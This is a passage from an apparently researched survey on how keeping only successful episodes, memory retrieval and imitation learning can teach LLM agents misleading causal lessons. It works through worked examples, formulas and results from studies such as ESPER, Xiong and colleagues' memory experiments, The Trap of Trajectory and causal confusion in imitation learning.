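Developers also keep only successful episodes in training, a practice called rejection sampling fine-tuning. A model attempts many tasks, and the developers fine-tune on the attempts that pass a test. For *Marathoner* (2026), a project on very long tasks, the model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs. The developers kept the 40,820 episodes that passed every test, or about a quarter if each program made one attempt per task. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) reports that the same practice discards about 61%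 of SWE-smith, a dataset of some 25,000 coding episodes.

Deleting failures can mislead a learner even if the agent chose its actions at random, so that nothing confounds their results.

### Successes without the number of attempts

Suppose an agent knows two ways to free up space on a full disk. It has tried method A 900 times, with 30% success, and method B 100 times, with 90% success. It chose between them without looking at the disk, so these rates reflect the methods' true effects. A store that keeps only successes then holds 270 episodes of method A and 90 of method B, so the worse method appears three times as often as the better one.

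Both methods have a 100% success rate in the store, so they differ only in their number of stored successes, which mostly reflects how often the agent tried each one. A higher aspiration level can correct a similar flaw in Gilboa and Schmeidler's summed score, but it can't help here because every stored result is the same.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives the general formula for a model that imitates successes exactly:

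$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Here $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the original agent took action $a$ in situation $s$, $Q(s,a)$ is the chance of success after that action, and $V(s)$ is the overall chance of success. For the first method this gives $0.9 \times 0.3 / 0.36 = 0.75$, so the imitator uses the worse method three times in four.

The imitator still does better than the original agent, succeeding 45% of the time instead of 36%. Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate. For a single decision, the relative gain equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates to their mean, weighting each action by how often the agent took it. In the example above, that is $(0.18/0.36)^2 = 0.25$, which matches the rise from 36% to 45%. The gain can be tiny. In Russo's example, an agent tosses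 a coin to choose between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating its successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always taking the better action.

Repeating the imitation helps if the agent collects new episodes each time. In the disk example, each round divides the odds in favor of the worse method by three, so they go from 9:1 to 3:1, 1:1, 1:3 and 1:9, and the success rate rises from 36% to 45%, 60%, 75% and 84%. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that this process converges to the best behavior among the actions the first agent sometimes took. Actions it never took keep a probability of zero. If developers fill the memory once and never refresh it, the agent gets only the first round of improvement.

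Russo's guarantee applies to a model that reproduces the stored proportions. A model with greedy decoding would always use the worse method and succeed 30% of the time, less often than the agent it learned from.

The guarantee also assumes that the learner sees the information the original agent used to choose its actions. The server log without severity breaks this assumption. It contains 415 successful restarts and 318 successful rollbacks, so an agent that imitates only the successes restarts in 57% of incidents, regardless of severity, and fixes 65% of all incidents. The agent that wrote the log fixed 73.3%. An agent that imitates *all* the episodes would restart half the time and fix 66.5%, so keeping only the successes slightly lowers the fix rate here.

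### How the filter creates a correlation

Suppose an agent makes 400 attempts, half of them at easy tasks. It follows a sound procedure half the time, regardless of how hard the task is. An attempt succeeds if the task is easy or the procedure is sound.

| | Sound procedure | Poor procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy task | 100 succeed | 100 succeed |
| Hard task | 100 succeed | 100 fail |

Over all 400 attempts, the procedure carries no information about the task, because half the tasks are easy under either one. Deleting the failures removes the bottom-right cell, and among the 300 successes

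$$P(\text{easy} \mid \text{sound, success}) = \frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/4} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad P(\text{easy} \mid \text{poor, success}) = \frac{1/4}{1/4 + 0} = 1.$$

Once failed episodes are discarded, a poor procedure appears only with easy tasks. The correlation between an easy task and a sound procedure, which was zero across all episodes, is −0.5 among those kept. Success is a collider here because both the task and the procedure affect it. This is not confounding, because the task and the procedure have no common cause.

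The new correlation can produce false lessons. Say easy tasks take 5 steps and hard ones take 15, whichever procedure the agent follows. Over all attempts, both procedures average 10 steps. In the store, the poor procedure averages 5 steps and the sound one still averages 10. A model that writes tips from these episodes could easily conclude that the poor procedure halves the work. Comparing easy tasks only with easy tasks would remove the illusion, but that requires a record of how hard each task was. (The drone games of CausalGame, which the section "What passive learners can still learn about causes" covers, also involve survivorship.)

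Plain imitation does better with this store. If the agent can tell that a task is hard, every stored example of a hard task shows the sound procedure. If it can't, it still copies the sound procedure two-thirds of the time, which raises its success rate from 75% to 83%. So in this example, collider bias is mostly a problem for systems that draw explicit conclusions from their successes, such as those that extract tips or rules.

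### Luck

Chance can also decide whether an action works. Suppose an agent can take a sure payoff of 1 or a gamble that pays 5 one time in ten and loses 1 otherwise. The gamble's average payoff is $0.1 \times 5 - 0.9 \times 1 = -0.4$. An agent that takes each option 500 times can expect 500 payoffs of 1, 50 payoffs of 5 and 450 losses of 1. The lesson an imitator learns from this log depends on the cut-off for keeping an episode.

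| Episodes kept | Share that gambled | Imitator's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 50% | 0.30 |
| Payoff above 0 | 9% | 0.87 |
| Payoff above 1 | 100% | −0.40 |

The low cut-off works well because it keeps every sure payoff and removes most of the gambles. If a developer keeps only the best episodes, the resulting agent always gambles.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, analyze this problem for agents such as Decision Transformer. These agents learn to predict an action from the situation and the episode's *return*, or total payoff. The developer then sets a high target return, and the agent takes the action that usually came before such a return. With a target of 5, it gambles. More data would not change this, because every episode with a return of 5 did begin with the gamble.

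Their theorem states when a target is safe. Let $I(\tau)$ be the feature of an episode $\tau$ that the target refers to, such as its return, and let $s_t$ and $a_t$ be the state and action at step $t$. An agent with unlimited data reliably reaches the target $z$ exactly when

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1},\, I(\tau) = z).$$

Knowing that an episode met the target must not change the probability of what the environment did at any step. The gamble violates this condition because it succeeds 10% of the time overall, but 100% of the time in episodes with a return of 5.

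Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of episodes in which the agent behaved similarly. One neural network sorts the episodes into clusters, and a second predicts the environment's next state with the cluster as an extra input. ESPER trains the first network to choose clusters that reveal what the agent did but don't improve the second network's predictions, so winning and losing gambles end up in the same cluster. It then trains the agent with each cluster's average return as the label for its episodes. In the example, every gamble is labeled −0.4, including the 50 that paid 5, and an agent given a target return of 1 takes the sure payoff. This works only because the losing gambles are still in the data.

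They tested ESPER on a small gambling task and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column, and half the recorded games come from a player that only tries that column. In the simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the player wins by making a 128 tile. The table shows each method's best average return, out of a maximum of 1. Conservative Q-Learning is an established method that estimates the value of each action instead of imitating recorded actions.

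| Task | Return as target | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In the game 2048, the agent that used raw returns did no better when trained on all 5 million steps than on 5% of them. When a simpler network replaced the transformer, that agent's score in Connect Four fell to 0.24, while ESPER's stayed at 0.99. But these are small games with clear rules. ESPER needs a decent model of how the environment responds, which would be much harder to learn for a live website or a customer. Paster and colleagues also warn that ESPER's training is sensitive to settings and can produce different clusters from the same data.

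Russo's proof that imitating successes never hurts is consistent with these failures because it applies when "success" means achieving the actual goal. Gambling would be right if the goal were a payoff of 5, but filtering on "more than 1" does harm when the goal is a high average. Russo simulates a choice among 100 actions. One reliably pays about 0.9, while the other 99 have an average payoff of 0.5 and tend towards extremes. Raising the cut-off at first helps to pick out the reliable action, and works better than a filter that matches the true goal. Past a certain point, the filter favors volatile actions that occasionally pay more, and the imitator becomes worse than the original agent.

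Some training pipelines try to screen out lucky guesses. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for robots and other physical agents, describes sampling four answers per question and favoring questions where the surviving answers agree. This should catch isolated flukes, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

### Firms that survive

Management researchers encountered the same problem much earlier. Jerker Denrell argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that managers learn from a biased sample, because failed firms disappear and the business press prefers successful ones. Risky practices that are unrelated to performance across all firms can then look beneficial among the survivors. In an article for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) explains Denrell's reasoning that risky strategies tend to end very well or very badly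 and cautious ones in the middle, so a study of top performers finds mostly risk-takers. Some experts on "best practices" told Denrell that they hadn't examined failures because they were interested in success.

*A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a 2012 model in which exceptional success can be a sign of lower merit, because it tends to occur where early luck makes later success more likely. If something similar holds for agents, the highest-scoring episode in a store may not be the best one to copy.

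Denrell also tells students that all successful executives brush their teeth. Failed ones presumably do too, but a sample of successes can't show that. Successful episodes likewise contain steps that contributed nothing. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single success-or-failure label doesn't show which of an episode's actions mattered, so a system that extracts lessons has to guess. In one of the paper's cases, ExpeL's memory held a rule that a household task ends once the object is beside a lit lamp. The rule contradicted the episode it was drawn from, and an agent that followed it failed a task it could solve without any memory.

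### What filtering removes

The case for filtering is that failed episodes contain errors, which imitation training copies along with everything else. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on the model's own episodes, once with a filter and once without, using 1,181 queries each time. The average score over several benchmarks was 0.405 before training, 0.421 after training on filtered episodes and 0.205 after training on unfiltered ones. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, the filtered version scored 0.618 and the unfiltered one 0.090. Strict filtering of memory stores has also raised accuracy, as the section "What agents do with the episodes they retrieve" describes.

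Filtering also does less harm where outcomes depend little on chance. In a fully predictable environment, repeating a successful sequence of actions from the same start succeeds again. ESPER then has nothing to average and reduces to using raw returns. Russo notes that text generation is predictable in this sense, because adding a given word to a given text always produces the same text. A model that solves a maths problem in one go therefore fits this case well, but an agent that deals with customers, websites and faults that sometimes clear up by themselves fits it less well.

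Keeping only successful episodes still keeps poor procedures that happened to work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares filters for episodes in which agents train other language models. Filtering by outcome alone gave a score of 26.13, by the agent's behavior alone 30.66, and by both 53.29.

The filter also depends on how accurately success is judged, and an inaccurate judge can leave a memory made up mostly of failures. ReasoningBank, a memory system by Ouyang and colleagues, uses a language model as the judge. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) checked that system's labels on the shopping tasks in WebArena. Of the tasks that the judge marked as successes, 52.9% had actually failed when the agent used a Gemini model, and 59.5% when it used a GPT model.

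### What failed episodes can add

Slinko and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on different mixtures of SWE-smith episodes and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. Their results suggest that much of the benefit of imitation doesn't depend on whether the imitated episodes succeeded.

| Training episodes | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
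| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| Both, unchanged | 28.5% |
| Both, without training on harmful steps in the failures | 32.2% |

Failed attempts alone produced about nine-tenths as much improvement as successful ones. Most steps in a failed attempt are probably competent work, such as finding the right file. The researchers checked 20 episodes by hand and found that mistakes made up at most 24% of the steps in failed attempts.

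For the last row, a second language model labelled each step of the failed episodes. Training then skipped the steps labelled harmful but left them in the text the agent reads, so that the agent could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them. The gain over training on successes alone is modest, at 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), and two training runs that differed only in random seed were 1.1 points apart on average. The labels were also poor, as the second model identified only 28% of the steps people had marked as harmful.

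Keeping only successful episodes may remove examples of how to recover from errors. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work on the command line, lists failed installations, version conflicts and dead-end repairs as episodes that teach diagnosis better than a final, working command does. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) added useful actions from an expert model's failed attempts to the training data. Their agent won 62% of the time on WebShop, a simulated online store, compared with roughly 53% for training on successes only, and it solved some previously unsolvable subtasks.

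A failed episode can still show how to reach a different goal. An agent that should have bought red shoes but bought blue ones has shown how to buy blue shoes. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) rewrites the goals of failed episodes in this way. On web and tool-use tasks, training on the relabelled data beat training on successes alone by 7.6 to 11.4 points across four models. Luck is still a problem, though, because Paster and colleagues' theorem covers final states as well as returns. An episode that reached its new goal by accident is a bad demonstration of how to reach it.

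The evidence on memory stores is more mixed. Ouyang and colleagues added failures to three systems on WebArena's shopping tasks. Synapse's success rate rose from 40.6% to 41.7%, and Agent Workflow Memory's fell from 44.4% to 42.2%. ReasoningBank, which has separate instructions for extracting lessons from failures, rose from 46.5% to 49.7%. The subset has fewer than 200 tasks, so each change amounts to only a handful of tasks. Ouyang and colleagues also found that ReasoningBank performed about equally well whether its judge was right 70% or 90% of the time. This suggests that noisy labels do little harm, but it may also mean much of the benefit comes from familiarity with the website, which a failed attempt provides too.

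In Lee and colleagues' comparison, lessons from failed episodes helped more than lessons from successes, and using both worked best. But lessons from failures alone caused the most new failures on tasks the agent could already solve.

Ferraz and colleagues let their retrieval-trained agent see its own first attempt before trying a task again. On the hard ALFWorld tasks, all 61 first attempts had failed, but seeing them substantially improved the second attempts. On ScienceWorld, where 2 of 64 first attempts had succeeded, seeing them made the second attempts worse. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the ScienceWorld training episodes may have been too similar for the agent to learn how to use a failed attempt.

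## What agents do with the episodes they retrieve

The retrieval examples so far assumed that an agent acts on the episodes in its prompt, but a language model could also ignore them or weigh them against what it already knows. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how retrieved episodes affect three agents that add to their own memory as they work.

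### Similar tasks, similar outputs

One agent answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing code. A second plans a car's path over the next three seconds, and a third identifies the type of attack from features of network traffic. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in most of the experiments. The records agent worked through 2,392 questions, the driving agent through 2,000 scenes and the intrusion detector through 1,200 traffic samples. For each task, the program retrieved the most similar past tasks and the agent's outputs for them. It retrieved four past tasks for the records agent, one for the driving agent and three for the intrusion detector.

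Xiong and colleagues then computed how similar each task was to the retrieved tasks and how similar the new output was to the retrieved outputs. When the tasks were more similar, the outputs tended to be more similar too, a pattern the researchers call *experience-following*. They also found it with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

The pattern is not necessarily a fault. Two nearly identical traffic scenes call for nearly identical paths, so an agent that drove well and ignored its memory would produce the same correlation. This is clear in the case of a synthetic agent from the study's later version, which has to predict a hidden linear function $y = w \cdot x$ of a list of numbers $x$. The correct answers for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ differ by exactly $w \cdot (x - x')$, so close inputs must have close answers.

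The main plots also show running averages over all tasks so far. As the memory fills up, the closest stored match for each new task tends to be more similar, so the average similarity drifts upwards. Two slowly drifting averages can look strongly correlated even when the underlying quantities are only weakly related across individual tasks.

A second experiment is more informative because it changes the memory directly. For the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues kept the retrieved scenes the same but replaced the agent's own stored paths with reference paths from the dataset. Only the stored outputs differed, so they must have caused any change in success. Under every storage rule, the agent initially performed better with the reference paths. The agent therefore uses the stored outputs, including the bad ones.

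*The Memory Curse in LLM Agents* describes a similar intervention on seven language models playing social dilemma games for up to 500 rounds. Access to a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. Replacing the history with invented cooperative records of the same length restored cooperation, so the content of the history caused the decline, not its length. The histories came from the game in progress rather than from a search over other tasks, but the result supports the general point that models act on the records they are given.

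### Storing everything or only what works

Xiong and colleagues compared four storage rules, each starting from the same small set of examples. The first kept the memory fixed, the second added every output, the third added only outputs that a language model judged correct, and the fourth added only outputs that matched the known correct answer. The fourth rule stands in for a careful human checker. The table gives success rates in percent and the final size of the records agent's memory.

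| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection | Final size (health records) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing new | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 | 100 |
| Everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 | 2,411 |
| Outputs a model judges correct | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 | 1,881 |
| Outputs that match the answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 | 1,012 |

The records agent did worse when it stored everything than when its memory stayed fixed, and the strict rule more than doubled the fixed memory's success rate. The agent that stored everything answered 13% of 2,392 questions correctly, so it added only about 310 correct records. Even counting the 100 records it started with, roughly five in six records in its final memory were wrong.

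More surprisingly, the model judge's rule nearly doubled success compared with the fixed memory, even though at least 58% of the records it added contained wrong answers. It added about 1,780 records, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly. A program that gives the wrong answer may still query the right tables, which would fit Slinko and colleagues' finding that failed coding episodes are useful for training.

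Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) revised the study under the same title for the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Ida's slides for a Japanese reading group, *最先端NLP勉強会2026* (2026), list the new figures. The results for the driving agent and the records agent barely changed, and the records agent now scores 16.75% with the fixed memory, 13.05% when storing everything and 38.50% with the strict rule. But the intrusion detector now scores 71.50%, 59.90% and 85.40% under the same three rules. Storing everything now lowers its score by almost 12 points compared with the fixed memory, although the choice of rule made little difference to this agent in the first version.

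The revision also tests three model judges: GPT-4o-mini, the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, and a GPT-4.1-mini fine-tuned on 300 labelled examples. The records agent's score rose from 26.19% with the first judge to 32.21% with the second and 34.66% with the third. The intrusion detector's score fell from 74.00% to 68.80% with the second judge, then rose to 79.50% with the third, so a generally stronger model is not always a better judge of a particular task.

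### How an error spreads

Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time when the record it retrieves is right, and 20% when the record is wrong. Suppose also that each new output becomes the record for the next similar task. If $q_k$ is the chance that the record is right after $k$ tasks, then

$$q_{k+1} = 0.8\,q_k + 0.2\,(1 - q_k).$$

If the first record is correct, the chance that each later record is correct falls to 80%, 68%, 61% and eventually 50%, and the agent's success rate falls with it. The agent is as capable as before, but it is now copying records that were themselves copied from earlier ones.

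In this example, if a checker discards every wrong output, the old correct record stays in place and the agent keeps succeeding 80% of the time. If the checker accepts every correct output but also half of the wrong ones, it recovers only a third of the loss, and success settles at 60%.

Xiong and colleagues' driving agent behaved roughly this way. When it stored everything or relied on a model judge, it fell further and further behind the version with reference paths. With the strict rule, it started behind, caught up, and moved slightly ahead after about 2,000 scenes. Ida suggests it could move ahead because the reference paths come from human driving and aren't necessarily the best ones to imitate. The synthetic agent, whose correct answers are exact, never overtook its error-free version.

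Bad records can also lower an agent's performance without spreading to new records. When Xiong and colleagues added noise to the driving agent's fixed memory, its performance dropped sharply within 500 scenes.

These experiments show that errors in retrieved records influence what an agent does next. A record that is accurate but causally misleading could influence it in the same way. However, the experiments don't involve confounding, because a program with a bug gives the wrong answer regardless of why an agent wrote it. They are therefore not evidence that agents misjudge what their actions cause.

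### Correct records that do not help

Some correct records were also poor guides to later tasks. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deletes a record once the agent has used it several times with low average success. When they measured success against the known answers, the rule raised the records agent's success rate from 38.89% to 42.65% and the intrusion detector's from 63.33% to 67.67%. The driving agent's rose by less than a percentage point. All three agents had stored only outputs that passed the strict check, so the rule mostly removed records that were right for their own tasks.

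The deleted records were about as similar to the new tasks as the remaining ones, but the agent's new outputs resembled the deleted records much less. Xiong and colleagues call this *misaligned experience replay*. It is the closest their study comes to showing an action that was right in one situation and unhelpful in a similar-looking one. But they don't identify what differed between the situations, so a hidden cause is only one possible explanation.

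The deletion rule can also mistake correlation for causation, because a record's average score is an observational success rate, like the rates in the server log. If the search retrieves a record mainly for hard questions, that record gets a low score even if it helps with them. The score also depends on an accurate judge. With a model judge in place of the known answers, the same rule lowered the intrusion detector's accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%.

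### The microwave example

*The Trap of Trajectory*, a benchmark paper from May 2026, tests more directly whether agents rely on correlations in memory that aren't causal. It uses ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop and LoCoMo, the last of which is a set of questions about conversations spanning weeks or months. It compares four memory systems. A-Mem and Mem0 search by vector similarity, while G-Memory and AriGraph link entries in a graph and search along the links. Each system was tested with the open models Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.6 and Mistral Small 3.2.

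The paper's opening example is an ALFWorld task in which the agent has to heat something and put it somewhere. The task category makes the search retrieve past episodes that mention a microwave, and it also makes "go to microwave" the right action. An agent could then pick up the habit of going to the microwave whenever the retrieved text mentions one. On heating tasks this habit is always right, so the success rate wouldn't reveal it. The habit would fail if the agent had to wash a plate and the search returned an episode in which someone had found a plate in the microwave.

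Here the task category is a *recorded confounder*, because the memory includes it. The paper's example of an *unrecorded confounder* is how well tuned an agent is. Well-tuned agents explore a room in a spiral and also succeed more often, but the memory doesn't record their tuning, so the spiral looks like a cause of success.

In the paper's *collider* example, cooling a tomato efficiently and finding it in a convenient place both shorten an episode. If the memory gives priority to episodes of fewer than eight steps, a certain countertop becomes associated with success, much as a poor procedure became associated with easy tasks when only successful episodes remained.

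The microwave habit is a mistake about what calls for an action, whereas the spiral and the countertop are mistakes about what leads to success. The benchmark defines its outcome as the agent's "action or prediction", so a high score shows that an agent followed a pattern, but not which of the two kinds of mistake it made.

### How the benchmark labels patterns

The labelling procedure first splits each episode into steps, starting a new one whenever the agent reads from or writes to memory. The variables are the query, memory, reasoning and response at each step, plus facts about the whole episode, such as its task category.

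It then draws a causal graph in which no arrow may run backwards in time. The arrows within a step come from recorded actions and observations, and each fact about the episode gets an arrow into the steps it governs. According to an appendix, a statistical method called the PC algorithm removes links between variables that are independent once others are held fixed. The rules of each environment supply some arrows in advance, such as the one from cooling a tomato to its temperature.

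Finally, the procedure looks for pairs of variables that correlate although no chain of arrows leads from one to the other. It labels a pair as follows:

1. If a recorded variable has arrows into both, the label is recorded confounding.
2. Otherwise, if no recorded path connects the two by way of an intermediate variable, the label is unrecorded confounding.
3. Otherwise, if one of the pair shares an effect with a true cause of the other, the label is collider bias.

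Time order rules out some arrows but doesn't establish any, since an earlier event need not cause a later one. The arrows from the task category are also partly assumed, so the graph can contain a common cause that the procedure put there. A further check offers some protection by requiring the correlation to disappear when the confounder is held fixed. In one ALFWorld example, the correlation between visiting the fridge first and succeeding falls from 0.62 to 0.03 among tasks of the same type.

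The labels for unrecorded confounding are weaker because the procedure assigns them by elimination. A real arrow missing from the graph, or the way the episodes were selected, could also put a correlation in this group. As written, the second rule would capture every collider pair, since the search has already excluded pairs connected by a chain of arrows. The appendix describes a different method for finding hidden causes, an extension of the PC algorithm called FCI, so the actual procedure was probably more careful than the printed one.

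The paper also checks its labels by intervening. For the household and science tasks, it replays episodes in the simulator with one variable held fixed. For conversations and shopping, a language model rewrites the episode. A confounder that isn't in the data can't be held fixed, so the paper uses a recorded effect of it instead and notes the remaining uncertainty.

Some of these checks don't make sense as described. In the spiral example, the test holds the style of exploration fixed, and the reported result is that the style still correlates with success. But something that never varies can't correlate with anything. In a shopping example, the test holds product descriptions fixed and shows no correlation with a successful purchase. Because the descriptions don't vary, that would be the result whatever the true causes were.

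The benchmark contains 21,972 validated pairs, but many of them are far from independent tests. Almost half (10,545) come from WebShop, where the analysis used 81 recorded episodes, so many of the WebShop pairs must share episodes.

### Accuracy and reliance on patterns

The paper tests an agent by inserting records that contain one of these patterns into the agent's memory and asking it a question partway through a task or at the end. The *spurious reasoning ratio* measures how often the agent follows the pattern. The table gives this ratio and the accuracy on the original tasks, both in percent, for the two graph-based systems with Llama 4.

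| Tasks | Memory system | Accuracy on clean tasks | Recorded confounder | Unrecorded confounder | Collider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | G-Memory | 83.4 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 34.2 |
| ALFWorld | AriGraph | 71.6 | 46.2 | 61.8 | 38.7 |
| ScienceWorld | G-Memory | 71.8 | 35.3 | 63.4 | 48.7 |
| ScienceWorld | AriGraph | 56.4 | 49.8 | 77.3 | 63.1 |
| LoCoMo | G-Memory | 52.4 | 67.8 | 39.5 | 56.3 |
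| LoCoMo | AriGraph | 58.7 | 72.4 | 44.9 | 61.5 |
| WebShop | G-Memory | 62.7 | 43.6 | 58.4 | 37.1 |
| WebShop | AriGraph | 67.4 | 48.3 | 81.7 | 42.6 |

*The Trap of Trajectory* reports that adding any of the memory systems improved accuracy on clean tasks but also made agents much more likely to follow the inserted patterns. On ScienceWorld, Llama 4 scored 52.7% without memory. G-Memory added 19 points, while AriGraph added fewer than 4, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 10 points across its runs.

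According to the paper, a search that finds relevant entries well finds misleading ones equally well, so retrieving less or filtering more can't separate the benefit from the risk. The table only partly supports this. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, AriGraph is less accurate than G-Memory and also relies more on all three kinds of pattern, so greater risk doesn't always come with greater benefit. The paper's correction method, CAMEL (see "Changing what memory stores and retrieves"), also reduces reliance on the patterns without lowering accuracy.

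Comparing against an agent with no memory exaggerates the problem, because that agent has never seen the inserted records and has no such pattern to follow. A fairer comparison would give the agent the same number of records with the correlation removed. That would show how much of the increase comes from the correlation and how much from having any related text in the prompt.

The benchmark also counts some reasonable answers as errors. In one question, the agent is told that someone visited the fridge first and must predict whether the task will succeed. The benchmark treats "yes" as the spurious answer, but "yes" is a good prediction if visiting the fridge first has a correlation of 0.62 with success and the agent knows nothing else. It would be a mistake to visit the fridge first *in order to* succeed. A ScienceWorld question tests causal understanding better, because the agent must judge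 whether systematic record-keeping is necessary for an experiment to work.

Unrecorded confounders produce the highest ratios on three of the four task sets. This makes sense, because a search can't filter by something the memory doesn't record, such as severity in the server log. But the labels for these patterns are also the least reliable.

LoCoMo is the exception, with the highest ratios for recorded confounders. The paper suggests that repeated co-occurrence in long conversations strengthens the links in graph-based memories. But A-Mem, which the paper classifies as vector-based, also has a higher ratio on LoCoMo for recorded confounders (58.9%) than for unrecorded ones (29.4%). The links may explain why the graph-based systems have higher ratios, but probably not why recorded confounders rank highest on LoCoMo.

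### When an action becomes the next episode

A misleading pattern stored in memory stays available for later tasks, while one in an ordinary prompt disappears when the conversation ends. *The Trap of Trajectory* also points out that an agent that acts on the pattern creates another episode containing it, which the agent can store as further evidence.

The severe incidents in the server log show how quickly this can happen. The original agent restarted the server in 10% of them and rolled back the software in the rest. Suppose a new agent retrieves five past severe incidents and does whatever was done in most of them. It restarts only if at least three of the five were restarts, which has a probability of

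$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.9\%.$$

The next 1,000 severe incidents would then add about 9 restarts to the log instead of 100. A reader of the new log might see almost nothing but rollbacks and take that as strong support for rolling back, although the new episodes mostly repeat the old habit.

The habit happens to be right in severe incidents. In mild incidents, the original agent rolled back only 10% of the time, although rolling back worked more often than restarting (96% versus 90%). The same copying rule would reduce rollbacks to about 0.9% of new mild incidents and remove most of the evidence that rolling back works better.

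Keeping only successful episodes would not prevent this. Among the successful episodes with mild incidents, 405 used a restart and 48 used a rollback, so an agent that copies the majority action from five retrieved episodes would still roll back only about 1% of the time. A strict filter stops wrong answers from multiplying, as it did for Xiong and colleagues' agents, but it still keeps episodes in which a second-best action worked.

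Feedback through memory can also be useful. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes an agent that adds each successful episode to its memory, so that successes provide better examples, which lead to more successes. This raised its success rate on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 73% to 89%. These tasks suit the approach because they are predictable. The higher success rate doesn't show whether the agent stopped trying actions that would have worked better.

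The evidence that causal mistakes reinforce themselves is still indirect. Xiong and colleagues let agents learn from their own growing memories, but they tracked wrong answers rather than causal mistakes specifically. *The Trap of Trajectory* inserted non-causal patterns and followed the agent's accuracy over the next few steps. Accuracy fell after a misleading retrieval and sometimes partly recovered, and the shape of the decline depended on the task and the memory system. An experiment that observed the whole process would have to start with a misleading correlation, let the agent store its own episodes over many tasks, and measure whether the correlation grows.

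## How imitators learn the wrong reason for an action

A model trained by imitation can learn to act on the wrong cue, for example by restarting a service because it is evening. Researchers call this causal confusion. Most of the basic work on it uses robots, video games and simulated cars, where a single input is easy to add or remove.

### The brake light

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with two models that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. Model A sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. Model B gets the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only model B drives well. Model A has learned to brake when the brake light is on. In the recordings this rule is almost always right, because drivers usually brake for more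 than a moment. When model A drives by itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian.

Let $X^t$ be the list of features in view at time $t$, and $A^t$ the driver's action. Some features, such as a pedestrian in the road, influence the action. The others, such as the brake light, are "nuisance variables". The previous state and action, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, influence both kinds of feature, so the light correlates with braking through the path brake light ← previous state and action → pedestrian in view → braking.

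De Haan and colleagues call $Z^t$ a confounder, meaning a common cause of something the model sees and the driver's action. In the server log, the confounder was a common cause of the agent's action and its outcome. The brake-light error is about why the driver braked, not what braking achieves.

In most prediction tasks, relying on the light would do little harm, because the light would accompany braking in the test data too. But an imitator's actions affect what it sees next. Once the model is driving, the light reflects the model's own last action instead of a competent driver's.

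One could check whether the light matters to the driver by switching it on and off by hand, which would not change the driver's braking. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, state a similar requirement for the imitator. Let $s$ stand for the factors that matter to the decision, $n$ for everything else in view, and $\pi(o)$ for the model's action after observation $o$. Then a robust imitator satisfies

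$$P(\pi(o) \mid do(s, n)) = P(\pi(o) \mid do(s, n')).$$

A model's action should not change when the irrelevant factors change from $n$ to $n'$. A model that always takes the same action meets this requirement, so a good imitator must also change its action when $s$ changes.

### Adding the previous action to the input

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks (MountainCar and a one-legged robot called Hopper) and three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown). In one version, the model received the expert's previous action along with the normal input, either as an extra number or as a small symbol on the screen. In the other, random noise replaced the number, or the screen had no symbol. Both versions used the same network architecture and demonstrations.

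Without the previous action, the models' scores approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. With it, they needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the model with the extra input predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings *better*, but scored lower when it played. (The paper also proposes a way to find the true causes by experiment, which the section "Testing actions instead of only observing them" covers.)

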